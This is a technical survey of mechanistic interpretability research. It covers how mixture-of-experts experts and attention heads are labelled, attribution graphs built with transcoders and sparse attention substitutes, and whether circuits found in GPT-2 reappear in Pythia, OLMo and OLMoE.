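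The best of many noisy scores is partly luck, and mixture-of-experts models have more scores to choose from. For each concept and number of neurons, OLMo-7B has 32 candidate probes, one per layer, while OLMoE has 1,024, one per expert, and Qwen3-30B has 6,144. OLMoE's scores are also noisier, because an average expert receives an eighth of the tokens, which leaves about 156 for the test, compared with 1,250 in a dense model. If every probe were really right 80% of the time, and their errors were independent, the best of 1,024 OLMoE probes would appear to be right about 90% of the time, and the best of 32 dense probes about 82%. Herbst and colleagues split their data into a training set and a test set and don't describe a third set for choosing the best probe.

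The trend with sparser routing has the same problem, because Mixtral has only 256 experts to choose from.

The probes also used only the tokens that the router sent to the expert. If 90% of those tokens have the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept gets an F1 score of 0.95, and the paper mentions no rebalancing. Tokens with the concept that went to other experts don't count as misses, so a "verb neuron" could score perfectly even if its expert receives only a tenth of all verbs.

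A fairer comparison would choose the expert on one half of the data and score it on the other half, over all tokens, with the neuron's activation set to zero whenever its expert doesn't run. This would take little compute, and the advantage may well remain, though smaller. Dense models did improve as the probes got more neurons, as expected when several neurons share a concept.

Even if each neuron in an expert does only one thing, the expert as a whole may do many. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, so it could do as many as 1,024 different things.

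### Labels for the strongest moments

Herbst and colleagues also described whole experts. For each expert, they ranked about 62,500 text snippets of 32 tokens by the size of the largest vector the expert added to the residual stream. A language model wrote a one-sentence label based on 20 of the top 40 snippets. A second model then used the label to try to distinguish ten of the other 20 from ten snippets chosen for other experts in the same layer. They did this for every expert in 14 layers of three models, and most labels scored above 0.8.

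Many of the labels are specific. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, and another completes the rules of role-playing games. One Qwen3-30B expert deals with the provinces and counties of Iran.

To check this without labels, they sorted the vocabulary into groups of similar tokens and compared each expert's tokens with the average for its layer. A score of 0 means the same mix of groups, and 1 means no overlap. They scored the tokens each expert receives and the tokens its output promotes. These are three of the experts in OLMoE:

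| Expert | Label | Received tokens, 10 groups | Received tokens, 5,000 groups | Promoted tokens, 10 groups | Promoted tokens, 5,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | closes LaTeX brackets | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | rules of role-playing games | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | names from Asia and Africa | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

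Expert 59 mostly receives ordinary words such as "and", "of" and "into", but it promotes words such as "raid" and "spell". Looking only at which tokens the router sends it would miss what makes it distinctive. The router sends expert 60 a narrow range of tokens, but its output is varied.

The results on the Pile are better evidence against the subject account than the low scores with 10 groups. Herbst and colleagues cite those scores because they take the 10 groups to represent broad topics, but their example of such a group is a set of word stems, including "analys" and "correl", which isn't a topic. A biology expert could therefore score low too.

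Herbst and colleagues then tested 30 OLMoE experts on sentences written to fit their labels, and ranked the experts in the layer by how much each promoted the expected next word. The labelled expert usually came first or in the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any expert that runs and pushes in the right direction is in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the labelled expert was inactive 80% of the time, but an average expert is inactive 87.5% of the time. The labels therefore predict when an expert runs, but the study doesn't show how much the model depends on that expert, because it measured contributions and never removed an expert.

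### What the router responds to

Lasy and colleagues started from the router. Their method uses the margin by which expert $e$ makes the cut, which is its score minus the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The expert runs when the margin is positive. For each sparse autoencoder feature $f$ active on a token, they estimated how much it adds to the margin:

$$c_{ef} = z_f\; d_f \cdot \nabla_x \left(s_e - \text{cutoff}\right)$$

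where $z_f$ is the strength of the feature and $d_f$ its direction in the stream. They kept the 20 features that most favoured each expert, had a language model describe each one, and grouped the descriptions of all features into about 50 clusters by meaning.

If an expert covered one subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. An expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Twenty features assigned at random to 50 equal clusters would land in $50\,(1 - 0.98^{20}) \approx 16.6$ of them. An expert's features are therefore somewhat related, but far from limited to one subject.

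Both ends of that scale are approximate. The subject account doesn't require exactly one cluster, because a medical expert could have features for anatomy, drugs and hospital records that fall into several. The chance figure of 16.6 is too high if the clusters are unequal in size. If five large clusters each held 13% of the features and the rest were spread evenly over the other 45, chance would give about 11, the same as the observed number. The features would then look like a random selection, which would fit the assortment account even better. Lasy and colleagues could settle this by shuffling the real features among the experts and counting the clusters again.

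Assigning each feature to only one expert may also raise the count. When two experts respond to the same topic, its features are divided between them, and other features fill the rest of their lists.

They also scored written explanations of when each expert runs. The scoring model saw 15 passages where the expert ran and 85 where it didn't. These are the average F1 scores:

| Basis of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
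|---|---|---|
| Always answer "it runs" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The 100 tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Passages where the expert runs | 0.42 | – |
| Passages sorted by feature | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The labelling method that scored above 0.8 in Herbst and colleagues' test did worse than a list of common tokens in Lasy and colleagues' test on OLMoE. These results conflict less than they appear to. Always answering yes would score 0.67 in Herbst and colleagues' balanced test, and their test snippets were among the 40 strongest out of 62,500. Lasy and colleagues tested labels on everything the expert processes, and a label that fits the strongest snippets can miss most of that.

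The best explanations aren't very good either. On gpt-oss-20b, the expert ran on fewer than half of the passages they flagged. They also list many triggers, so some of their advantage may come from being longer.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why a router would mix unrelated features. First, the toy models imply that features that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Second, training penalises uneven use of the experts, so when a small batch covers only a few subjects, the penalty spreads each subject over all the experts. The second reason looks weak for OLMoE, which trained on batches of 4 million tokens, enough to cover a great many subjects, unless the penalty applied to smaller pieces of each batch.

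### Telling a task from an assortment

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, since the same expert can have clean neurons, narrow outputs and mixed routing. The real conflict is over Herbst and colleagues' assumption that the router sends each expert a coherent family of tokens. They use it to get from clean neurons to a single label for the expert, and Lasy and colleagues' results are evidence against it.

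Counting clusters can't refute the task account, though. An expert that closes brackets would do the same thing in equations, code and citations, even though the features for these fall into different clusters. Deciding between the accounts requires looking at what the expert does with each kind of input.

Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b would be a good one to study first. According to Lasy and colleagues, it responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", electronic components such as "diode", the endings of brand names, and technical notation. A researcher would draw a random sample of all the tokens it receives, not just the strongest, and sort them by these triggers. They would use half of the sample to find the 5% of the expert's 2,880 neurons that contribute most on the injury words. Then, on the other half, they would replace those neurons' activations with their averages, keep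 the routing fixed, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become for each kind of token.

The damage should spread to the diodes and brand names if the expert performs one operation, and stay mostly limited to the injuries if it holds several separate functions. Neurons that are active on every token would also spread the damage, so the comparison needs random sets of neurons with similar average activation. The LaTeX expert in OLMoE would be a useful second case because it is the strongest candidate for a task specialist.

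The result may still depend on how loosely one defines a task. Expert 5 in layer 11 of OLMoE got the label "second half of common abbreviations" because 11 of the 20 snippets behind the label contained "i.e.". In other snippets it completed "N" to "Nissen" and "j" to "jungle", and the label scored only 0.46. One could describe this expert as performing a single task, finishing words from their first letters, or as storing an assortment of unrelated words. The second description is safer for an analyst who finds the expert in a circuit, because it reminds them to check which word the expert was finishing.

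## Very wide models and the move from heads to learned features

A single expert may do too many things for one description to fit it, and the same may be true of an attention head in a very wide model. Very wide models also have far more heads, which breaks assumption 8, that there are few enough heads to inspect one by one.

### What grows, and how fast

The table compares GPT-2 small with Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models. Bainsla lists Gemma 4's dimensions, and its vocabulary size comes from *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026).

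| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 1,920 | 16,128 |
| Width of the stream | 768 | 5,376 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions one head's values can read | 64 | 256 local, 512 global | 128 |
| Share of the stream | 8.3% | 4.8% local, 9.5% global | 0.8% |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 | 262,144 | 128,256 |
| Entries in one token-by-token table | 2.5 billion | 68.7 billion | 16.4 billion |

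As models get larger, the number of head pairs that might compose grows much faster than the number of heads. Llama 3.1 405B has about 129 million such pairs, compared with 9,504 in GPT-2 small.

The share of the stream that one head can read follows no clear trend across models. A global head in Gemma reads a slightly larger share than a GPT-2 head and eight times as many dimensions, so it has room for many more unrelated functions. A Llama head can read less than 1% of the stream, so an analyst can use the weights alone to rule out much of what the head might be reading.

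The size of a QK or OV table depends only on the vocabulary. At one entry per second, a person would need 80 years to read one of GPT-2's tables and about 2,200 years to read one of Gemma's. Because Gemma uses rotary positions, each of its local heads has a separate QK table for each of the 1,024 distances its window allows.

Software can still handle these tables. A local head's OV table in Gemma has rank at most 256, so it is the product of two matrices with 67 million entries each, and a program can compute any row on demand or search for the largest entries. But the table describes only the route from the embedding through one head to the logits. For a head in layer 40, it leaves out the outputs of the 39 layers before it, which the head also reads.

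Individual heads can be hard to interpret even in models that have few of them. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) cites a study in which attempts to interpret GPT-2's heads individually failed for more than 90% of them.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues ran the first serious test of circuit analysis on a large model. They studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads, answers multiple-choice exam questions. The model is given a question and four options labelled A to D, and must give the letter of the correct one.

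On multiple-choice questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give the letter of the answer, which is about chance, but 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The 70-billion version scored 68% and 65%. So matching an answer to its letter is a separate skill that only the large model had, and Lieberum and colleagues looked for the circuit behind that skill rather than for the stored knowledge.

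The researchers began with the technique that needed the least compute. With the final normalisation held at its recorded value, one run of the model gives the direct effect of every head and MLP on the logits of the four letters. Averaged over 128 questions, 45 of the 5,200 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect, so they needed activation patching only for those 45. When they copied all 45 outputs from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

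Plotting attention patterns also worked as it does in GPT-2, and the 32 heads fell into four rough groups. The most interesting group, which Lieberum and colleagues call the correct letter heads, attends from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copies it. Other heads attend about equally to all four letters, attend mostly to one fixed letter, or seem to amplify what is already in the residual stream. Head 18 of layer 24 has little direct effect but a large total effect. It reads the text of the correct answer and passes information to the queries of the correct letter heads, which is ordinary query composition.

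Finding the correct letter heads was easier than learning what they match on. To study the matching, the researchers collected the heads' queries and keys from 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and kept only the three directions with the most variation. The heads chose letters just as well with these three dimensions as with all 128. This is partly expected, because the averages for four letters always fit into three dimensions once their common mean is subtracted.

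Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list", and changed the prompts to test this. Changing the separators between the options made no real difference. When random capital letters replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When numbers replaced the letters, Chinchilla itself did badly and the correct-letter heads seemed to play no part.

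The three dimensions therefore appear to mix a general feature for position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. The researchers described the head's behaviour in a few lines of code, but cautioned that the variable names were only roughly right. They also couldn't explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The analysis took a lot of manual work and covered only the last few steps of one task.

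### Building a graph of features

Since then, most of the field has switched from describing a large model's own parts to describing a substitute. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls this the dominant remedy. In the best-known version, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model and of Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders.

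As in the transcoder for gpt-oss-20b, each feature writes to its own layer and to all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises many active features. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

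Cross-layer transcoders shorten explanations. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer produce a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder instead has Copenhagen features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers.

The researchers next make the substitute match the model on one prompt. They run the original model and add back, at every layer and position, the part of the MLP output that the features missed. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors. The resulting network gives exactly the model's output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses that this holds only on that prompt, because the added errors were computed on it.

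Every route between two features is now linear, so the researchers can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ times the summed strength of all the routes between them, through the residual stream and through the OV circuits of heads. For example, suppose a feature on the word "Digital" has activation 5 and a head gives that word 0.6 of its attention. If one unit of the feature, passed through the head's OV circuit, adds 0.4 to the input of a later "say D" feature, that head contributes $5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 1.2$ to the edge. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold. The method is the 2021 path expansion with learned features in place of neurons.

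These graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Pruning the least influential nodes typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The analyst then groups similar features by hand and tests the resulting explanation by changing their activations in the original model. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" makes it answer 98 instead of 95, as if the last digit came from adding 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but it gives 91.

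Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later collaborated on replications and extensions, according to Neuronpedia.

### How faithful the substitute is

In the hardest test, the transcoder replaces the MLPs and its errors are not added back. On prompts where the 18-layer model gave the right next token with less than 80% confidence, the substitute predicted the same token half the time. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error (zero for a perfect copy) was 11.5% with 88 active features per token for the 18-layer model, and 21.7% with 235 for Haiku.

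Two other measures apply to the graphs. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit to nodes whose direct inputs are mostly explained. On an example prompt from *Circuit Tracing*, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. Later gains have been small. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the layers share one budget of 360 active features per token. Over 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 compared with a fixed budget for each layer.

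Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the real model, which is good enough to decide which experiments to run. But when they made the same change to the substitute and the real model, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the discrepancies compounded over the following layers.

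Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 published transcoders with the neurons they replace, and found that over half of feature activations in late layers came from features that closely match a single neuron. In the Gemma 3 transcoders, this share rose from 58% for the 1B model to 83% for the 27B model. Most other features changed from one training run to the next. In a dictionary of 1 million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second run.

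They also built a substitute from the model's own neurons, keeping the most active ones and correcting their summed output with one trained matrix. It predicted the original model's outputs better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP's output worse. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to have little effect on what the model does. Transcoders still did better on narrow concepts such as particular two-word phrases. Across 1,500 such phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

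### Why the model looked there

Freezing the attention patterns leaves the QK circuit out of the graph. In the example with "Digital", the 0.6 is taken as given, and nothing in the graph explains why the head attended to that word. For many prompts, that is what needs explaining. When Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph shows only that it answers "B" because there is a "B" in the prompt. Such a graph would be just as uninformative about Chinchilla's correct letter heads. The interventions in these case studies also kept the patterns fixed, so they couldn't reveal an effect that works by redirecting attention.

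Kamath and colleagues fill the gap with the algebra of the QK circuit. They use sparse autoencoders to write the stream at each position as a sum of features with directions $d_f$ and activations $a_f$, plus an unexplained remainder. The attention score is bilinear, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{f,\,g} a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\;\, d_f^T W_{QK}\, d_g \;+\; \text{terms with a remainder}$$

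With 100 active features at each position, this gives 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. All 1,920 heads of Gemma 4 31B would give 19 million, so the relevant heads have to be identified first. Kamath and colleagues do this by computing how much of each edge of the graph passes through each head. This works only if no edge passes through a chain of several heads, because the number of possible chains grows exponentially with depth. They avoid such chains by placing features in the residual stream at every layer, but this makes the steps through the MLPs nonlinear, whereas with transcoders they are linear.

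In the multiple-choice example, the important heads attend to tokens carrying a "correct answer" feature. They do this to some degree in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for an answer to a multiple-choice question. Adding the feature to a wrong option's tokens and suppressing it on the right option's changed Haiku's answer. In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues thought that the correct answer reaches the letter heads mainly through their queries. The two models may work differently, but the studies also used different tools.

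The induction example is more complicated than the textbook mechanism. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the heads that retrieve "Sally" attend based on two features, one for names in general and one for names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers scaled down the aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys of the relevant heads (3% to 10% of all heads), Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead. When they also froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many heads, presumably because later heads otherwise compensate.

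A large term explains why a score is high, but softmax makes positions compete, so the analyst also needs to know why other positions scored lower. The method provides the terms for those positions too, but a person has to search through them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* addresses the same question by looking for the low-dimensional parts of the residual stream that cause a head to attend to a position. It uses a single run of the model and no trained substitute.

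### Replacing the attention layer

He and colleagues, of the OpenMOSS group at Fudan University, replace attention itself. Their substitute layer, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), has thousands of small heads. Each reads one direction $w_v$ of the stream and writes one direction $w_o$:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\; w_v^h \cdot x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

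Only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ write at a given position. For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 such heads replace the original 32, and 128 are active per token. The replacement layer has eight times as many parameters as the original.

Each small Lorsa head is easier to label than a full attention head. One in Pythia-160M does induction only for the word "you". In Llama, when the prompt is "36+62=", three heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6, and one to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 fits all three. In automatic tests of how well a written description predicts activity, Lorsa heads scored about the same as sparse autoencoder features, better in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3.

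The simplification applies only to the OV side. Accuracy dropped when He and colleagues shrank the queries and keys, so they kept these at full size and had groups of heads share them. Explaining where a Lorsa head attends still requires explaining a full QK circuit.

In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that use Lorsa in place of the attention layers and transcoders in place of the MLPs (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Each attention node comes with the feature pairs that contribute most to its attention score (Neuronpedia, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*). The announcement doesn't include faithfulness scores, which matter because Kamath and colleagues had tried a different attention substitute and found that its errors built up across layers until error terms dominated the graphs.

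*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead of the analysis, training a finished model further so that most of its attention weights become zero. Accounting for 90% of an edge between two features took 3.4 times fewer heads on average in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. The explanation applies to the retrained model rather than the original, which is also a problem with converting TinyLlama to bilinear MLPs.

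### What single heads do in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Luger and colleagues went back to individual heads with HeadVis, which shows how a head behaves over a broad sample of text, not just on one task. They examined four heads in Haiku.

The first performs induction on sounds. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because its QK circuit matches the "ee" sound. Its OV circuit then copies the line break, just as an ordinary induction head would.

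The second is an early head that previous work had studied for its role in measuring line width. It also attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which Haiku's tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", and between the pieces of long words. The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. A sweep over years showed that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, which neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed.

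The third is the head behind the multiple-choice answers, which are only a small part of what it does. It is also active when the model labels the sentiment of a sentence or tracks who is speaking in a dialogue, and each time it attends to content that the model has marked as relevant. The marks are different features, nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues suspect that this is one general behaviour, but they had no description precise enough to test.

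The last head connects places that don't belong together. In 98% of 185 sentences listing four cities from a country and one from elsewhere, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. This is because a country and its own cities have a cosine similarity of +0.17 in the residual stream, which the head's query and key matrices turn into −0.47. Yet many of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text didn't fit the pattern. In one, it attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a" because an earlier head had written a feature for Zambia at that "a", which can't be seen from the tokens alone.

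These cases suggest two ways in which a head can be the wrong unit of analysis. A head can hold several behaviours, and it can do this cleanly because it writes along many directions, whereas a neuron writes along only one. A behaviour can also be spread over several heads. He and colleagues report this for about 25% of their Lorsa heads, but Luger and colleagues say there is no confirmed example in a real language model. The two groups may be using different definitions. He and colleagues' "you" head draws about equally on two Pythia heads, each of which is a recognisable induction head by itself. Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that makes sense only when the heads are viewed together.

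Lorsa may also split behaviours too finely. Copying is one behaviour that works for any word, but each Lorsa head writes only one direction, so Lorsa has to divide copying among a "you" head, a last-names head and so on.

### An exact sum or a readable one

The 2021 expansion is complete for any given text, even in Gemma 4 31B, but it has too many terms to read, and most of them mean little on their own.

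A person can often name the terms in an attribution graph, but their sum is exact only because it includes error terms, which nobody can interpret or trace further back. In one of the worst cases, Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. The features can also reproduce the right output through the wrong mechanism, as happened in toy-model work on cross-layer transcoders.

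Large dictionaries bring back some of the old problems. The 30 million features of Haiku's transcoder form 900 trillion pairs, over 10,000 times the entries in one of Gemma's token tables. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest links between features are meaningless because they connect features that are never active together. The links became readable when the team kept only the features active on two-digit addition. Features can also be too narrow, and they became more specific as the dictionaries grew. In a set of twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve.

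The neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues do not require training a substitute, but they leave hundreds of neurons to describe. Attention needs separate treatment with either approach.

### Many heads, few readers

Assumption 8 is false for any model much larger than GPT-2 small, but no equation in the framework depends on it. Software can rank 16,128 heads as well as it can rank 144, and the weights still determine whether one component can pass information to another. Lieberum and colleagues found the important heads in Chinchilla with the same tools that researchers had used on GPT-2, but had trouble interpreting them. Learned features help most with that interpretation.

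A claim based on features should come with the share of the output that the features leave unexplained. It should also be tested by intervening on the original model with attention free to change, since a graph built on frozen attention patterns can't predict how the intervention will change attention.

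## Whether circuits found in GPT-2 reappear in other models

Researchers found most of the best-known circuits in GPT-2 models. The tools they developed on GPT-2 also worked on Chinchilla, but the circuits themselves may not reappear in other models. If the circuits are specific to GPT-2, researchers can learn little about Llama or Gemma from them.

A claim that the IOI circuit "holds up" in another model can mean any of four things:

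- The model has heads of the same types, such as name movers, whether or not it uses them for IOI.
- The model solves IOI with the same algorithm, which is to notice which name occurred twice, steer attention away from it and copy the other one.
- Those heads matter, so the model gets IOI wrong without them.
- The heads sit at similar depths.

The evidence that GPT-2's circuits reappear in other models is strong for types of attention head and weaker for other aspects of the circuits. A model can have name mover heads without relying on them for indirect object identification (IOI), and two models can implement the same algorithm with heads at different depths.

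### Heads of the same type

Researchers have found induction heads in GPT-2, Pythia, Mistral, Gemma and Claude models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) adds the dense OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts OLMoE to this list, and also tests Pythia 1B. Xu used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair A B once and ending in A. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to B at least 50 times as strongly as to an average other token, or with about 16% of its attention. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B each have three such heads, and OLMoE has four.

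The models rarely predicted B even with these heads intact, and almost never did with them zeroed. OLMo went from 20 correct predictions out of 2,000 to one, and Pythia from 81 to five. In OLMoE, zeroing random heads from the same layers did almost three quarters as much damage as zeroing these heads. A random pair that has occurred once is weak grounds for a prediction, so this is a poor test of how much the models rely on induction. Ordinary web text gave a clearer result for OLMoE. At positions where the next token had already appeared, removing the four heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random ones.

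*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong et al., 2024) reports successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models. The OV circuit of these heads maps a token to the next one in an ordered series, so attending to "Monday" raises the logit of "Tuesday".

The widest survey is by Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They label heads from the weights alone, using the table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ from the 2021 framework. For a relation $R$, such as country to capital, they collect pairs of tokens $(s, t)$ such as France and Paris, and give each head the score

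$$\phi_R = \frac{\text{number of pairs where } t \text{ is among the } k \text{ tokens the head promotes most for } s}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

A head gets the label if it scores at least 15%. For most relations $k$ is 10, or 25 in Llama because its larger vocabulary has more spellings of each word. As a check, they scored random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In five of the six models, no random matrix got a label. In GPT-2 XL five did, compared with 250 real heads.

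| Relation | GPT-2 XL (1,200 heads) | Phi-2 (1,024) | Pythia 6.9B (1,024) | Llama 3.1 70B (5,120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies names | 71 | 25 | 27 | 14 |
| Country to capital | 60 | 17 | 26 | 26 |
| Adjective to comparative | 45 | 47 | 27 | 25 |
| Word to its first letter | 4 | 5 | 13 | 19 |
| Year to the next year | 47 | 16 | 14 | not tested |

All four models have heads for each relation they were tested on, but in very different proportions. Name copiers make up 6% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and 0.3% in Llama 3.1 70B, and Llama 3.1 8B has only three name copiers. The Llama counts are lower even though the test for Llama accepted the right name anywhere in the top three tokens, while for the other models it had to be first.

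The labels also predict which tasks a model fails when the labelled heads are removed. In Pythia 12B, zeroing the country-to-capital heads cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0% and barely changed accuracy on other tasks. Zeroing equal numbers of random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads at a time, though, so this shows only that the labelled heads matter as a large group. The drops were often smaller in Llama.

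Elhelo and Geva also found all the name movers and negative name movers that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small, plus 25 more heads with similar functions, about a sixth of the model's heads. A model evidently has far more heads of a given type than any one circuit uses, so an analyst can't learn how Llama does IOI just by finding name movers in it.

Elhelo and Geva found that in the Llama models, heads in the same group, which share keys and values, often had the same label, or one promoted what the other suppressed. Bayram's results suggest less similarity within groups, since most groups with a retrieval head had only one or two. The two findings are compatible because the labels ignore where a head attends, which differs between heads in a group.

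### The same algorithm

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found the IOI circuit again in GPT-2 medium, which has twice as many layers as GPT-2 small. It also found that a task about the colours of listed objects uses mostly the same heads, with about 78% overlap. Adjusting four middle-layer heads to act as they do in IOI raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is good evidence that the two tasks share an algorithm, because there would otherwise be no reason for the adjustment to help.

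*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked several circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Abilities appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. The attention heads performing a given function sometimes changed during training, but the algorithm stayed the same, and it often carried over from one model size to another. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

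Both studies compared models from the same family, which share a tokenizer, training data and block design. The best example of a circuit reappearing across families is still the plural-pronoun circuit that Dang and colleagues traced in both GPT2-medium and Qwen3-1.7B.

### Four tasks in three models

The most direct test of whether the same heads matter in different families is a second paper by the same Xu, Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. It covers Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and four tasks:

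- IOI, on 500 prompts.
- Greater-than, on 500 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is right.
- Successor, on 118 sequences of five days, months, ordinals or numbers, where the model gives the next item.
- Variable binding, on 500 prompts that say where two people live and then ask about one of them.

Xu chose words that are single tokens in all three vocabularies, so differences in tokenization can't explain the results.

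The method starts with a guess about where useful heads should attend, and for IOI there are four. Previous-token and induction heads should show their usual attention patterns. Name movers should attend from the end of the prompt to the indirect object, and S-inhibition heads from the same position to the subject. Xu measures every head's attention to each target, then keeps every head above a threshold for the first two groups and the top five for the other two. Xu then replaces the outputs of a whole group with their averages over the prompts and records how often the model still ranks the right answer first. As a control, Xu does the same to ten random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers.

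These are the changes in IOI accuracy, in percentage points. Where Xu reports the ten controls, their mean and standard deviation are in brackets.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover pattern | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
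| S-inhibition pattern | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Pythia seems to perform IOI mainly with previous-token heads, OLMo with heads that attend to the subject, and OLMoE with heads that attend to the indirect object. Xu concludes that the method carries over to new models but the circuits don't, and that "what is the circuit for capability X" is the wrong question to ask across model families.

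The differences are real, but they don't show that the three models use different algorithms.

Removing an early part of a circuit can do more damage than removing a late part, even when the late part works exactly as it does in GPT-2. When Xu removed Pythia's name-mover and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model began to favour the subject's name, with the average margin going from +4.00 to −0.47 logits. One would expect this if Pythia has the GPT-2 mechanism in its later layers and that mechanism depends on input from previous-token heads. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads feed the induction heads, but removing Pythia's induction heads lowered accuracy by only one point, so the link in Pythia must be a different one.

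The table of ten controls has no row for the previous-token heads, which the Pythia result depends on. However, the same ablation didn't change Pythia's accuracy on the greater-than task at all, which is indirect evidence that it doesn't simply break the model.

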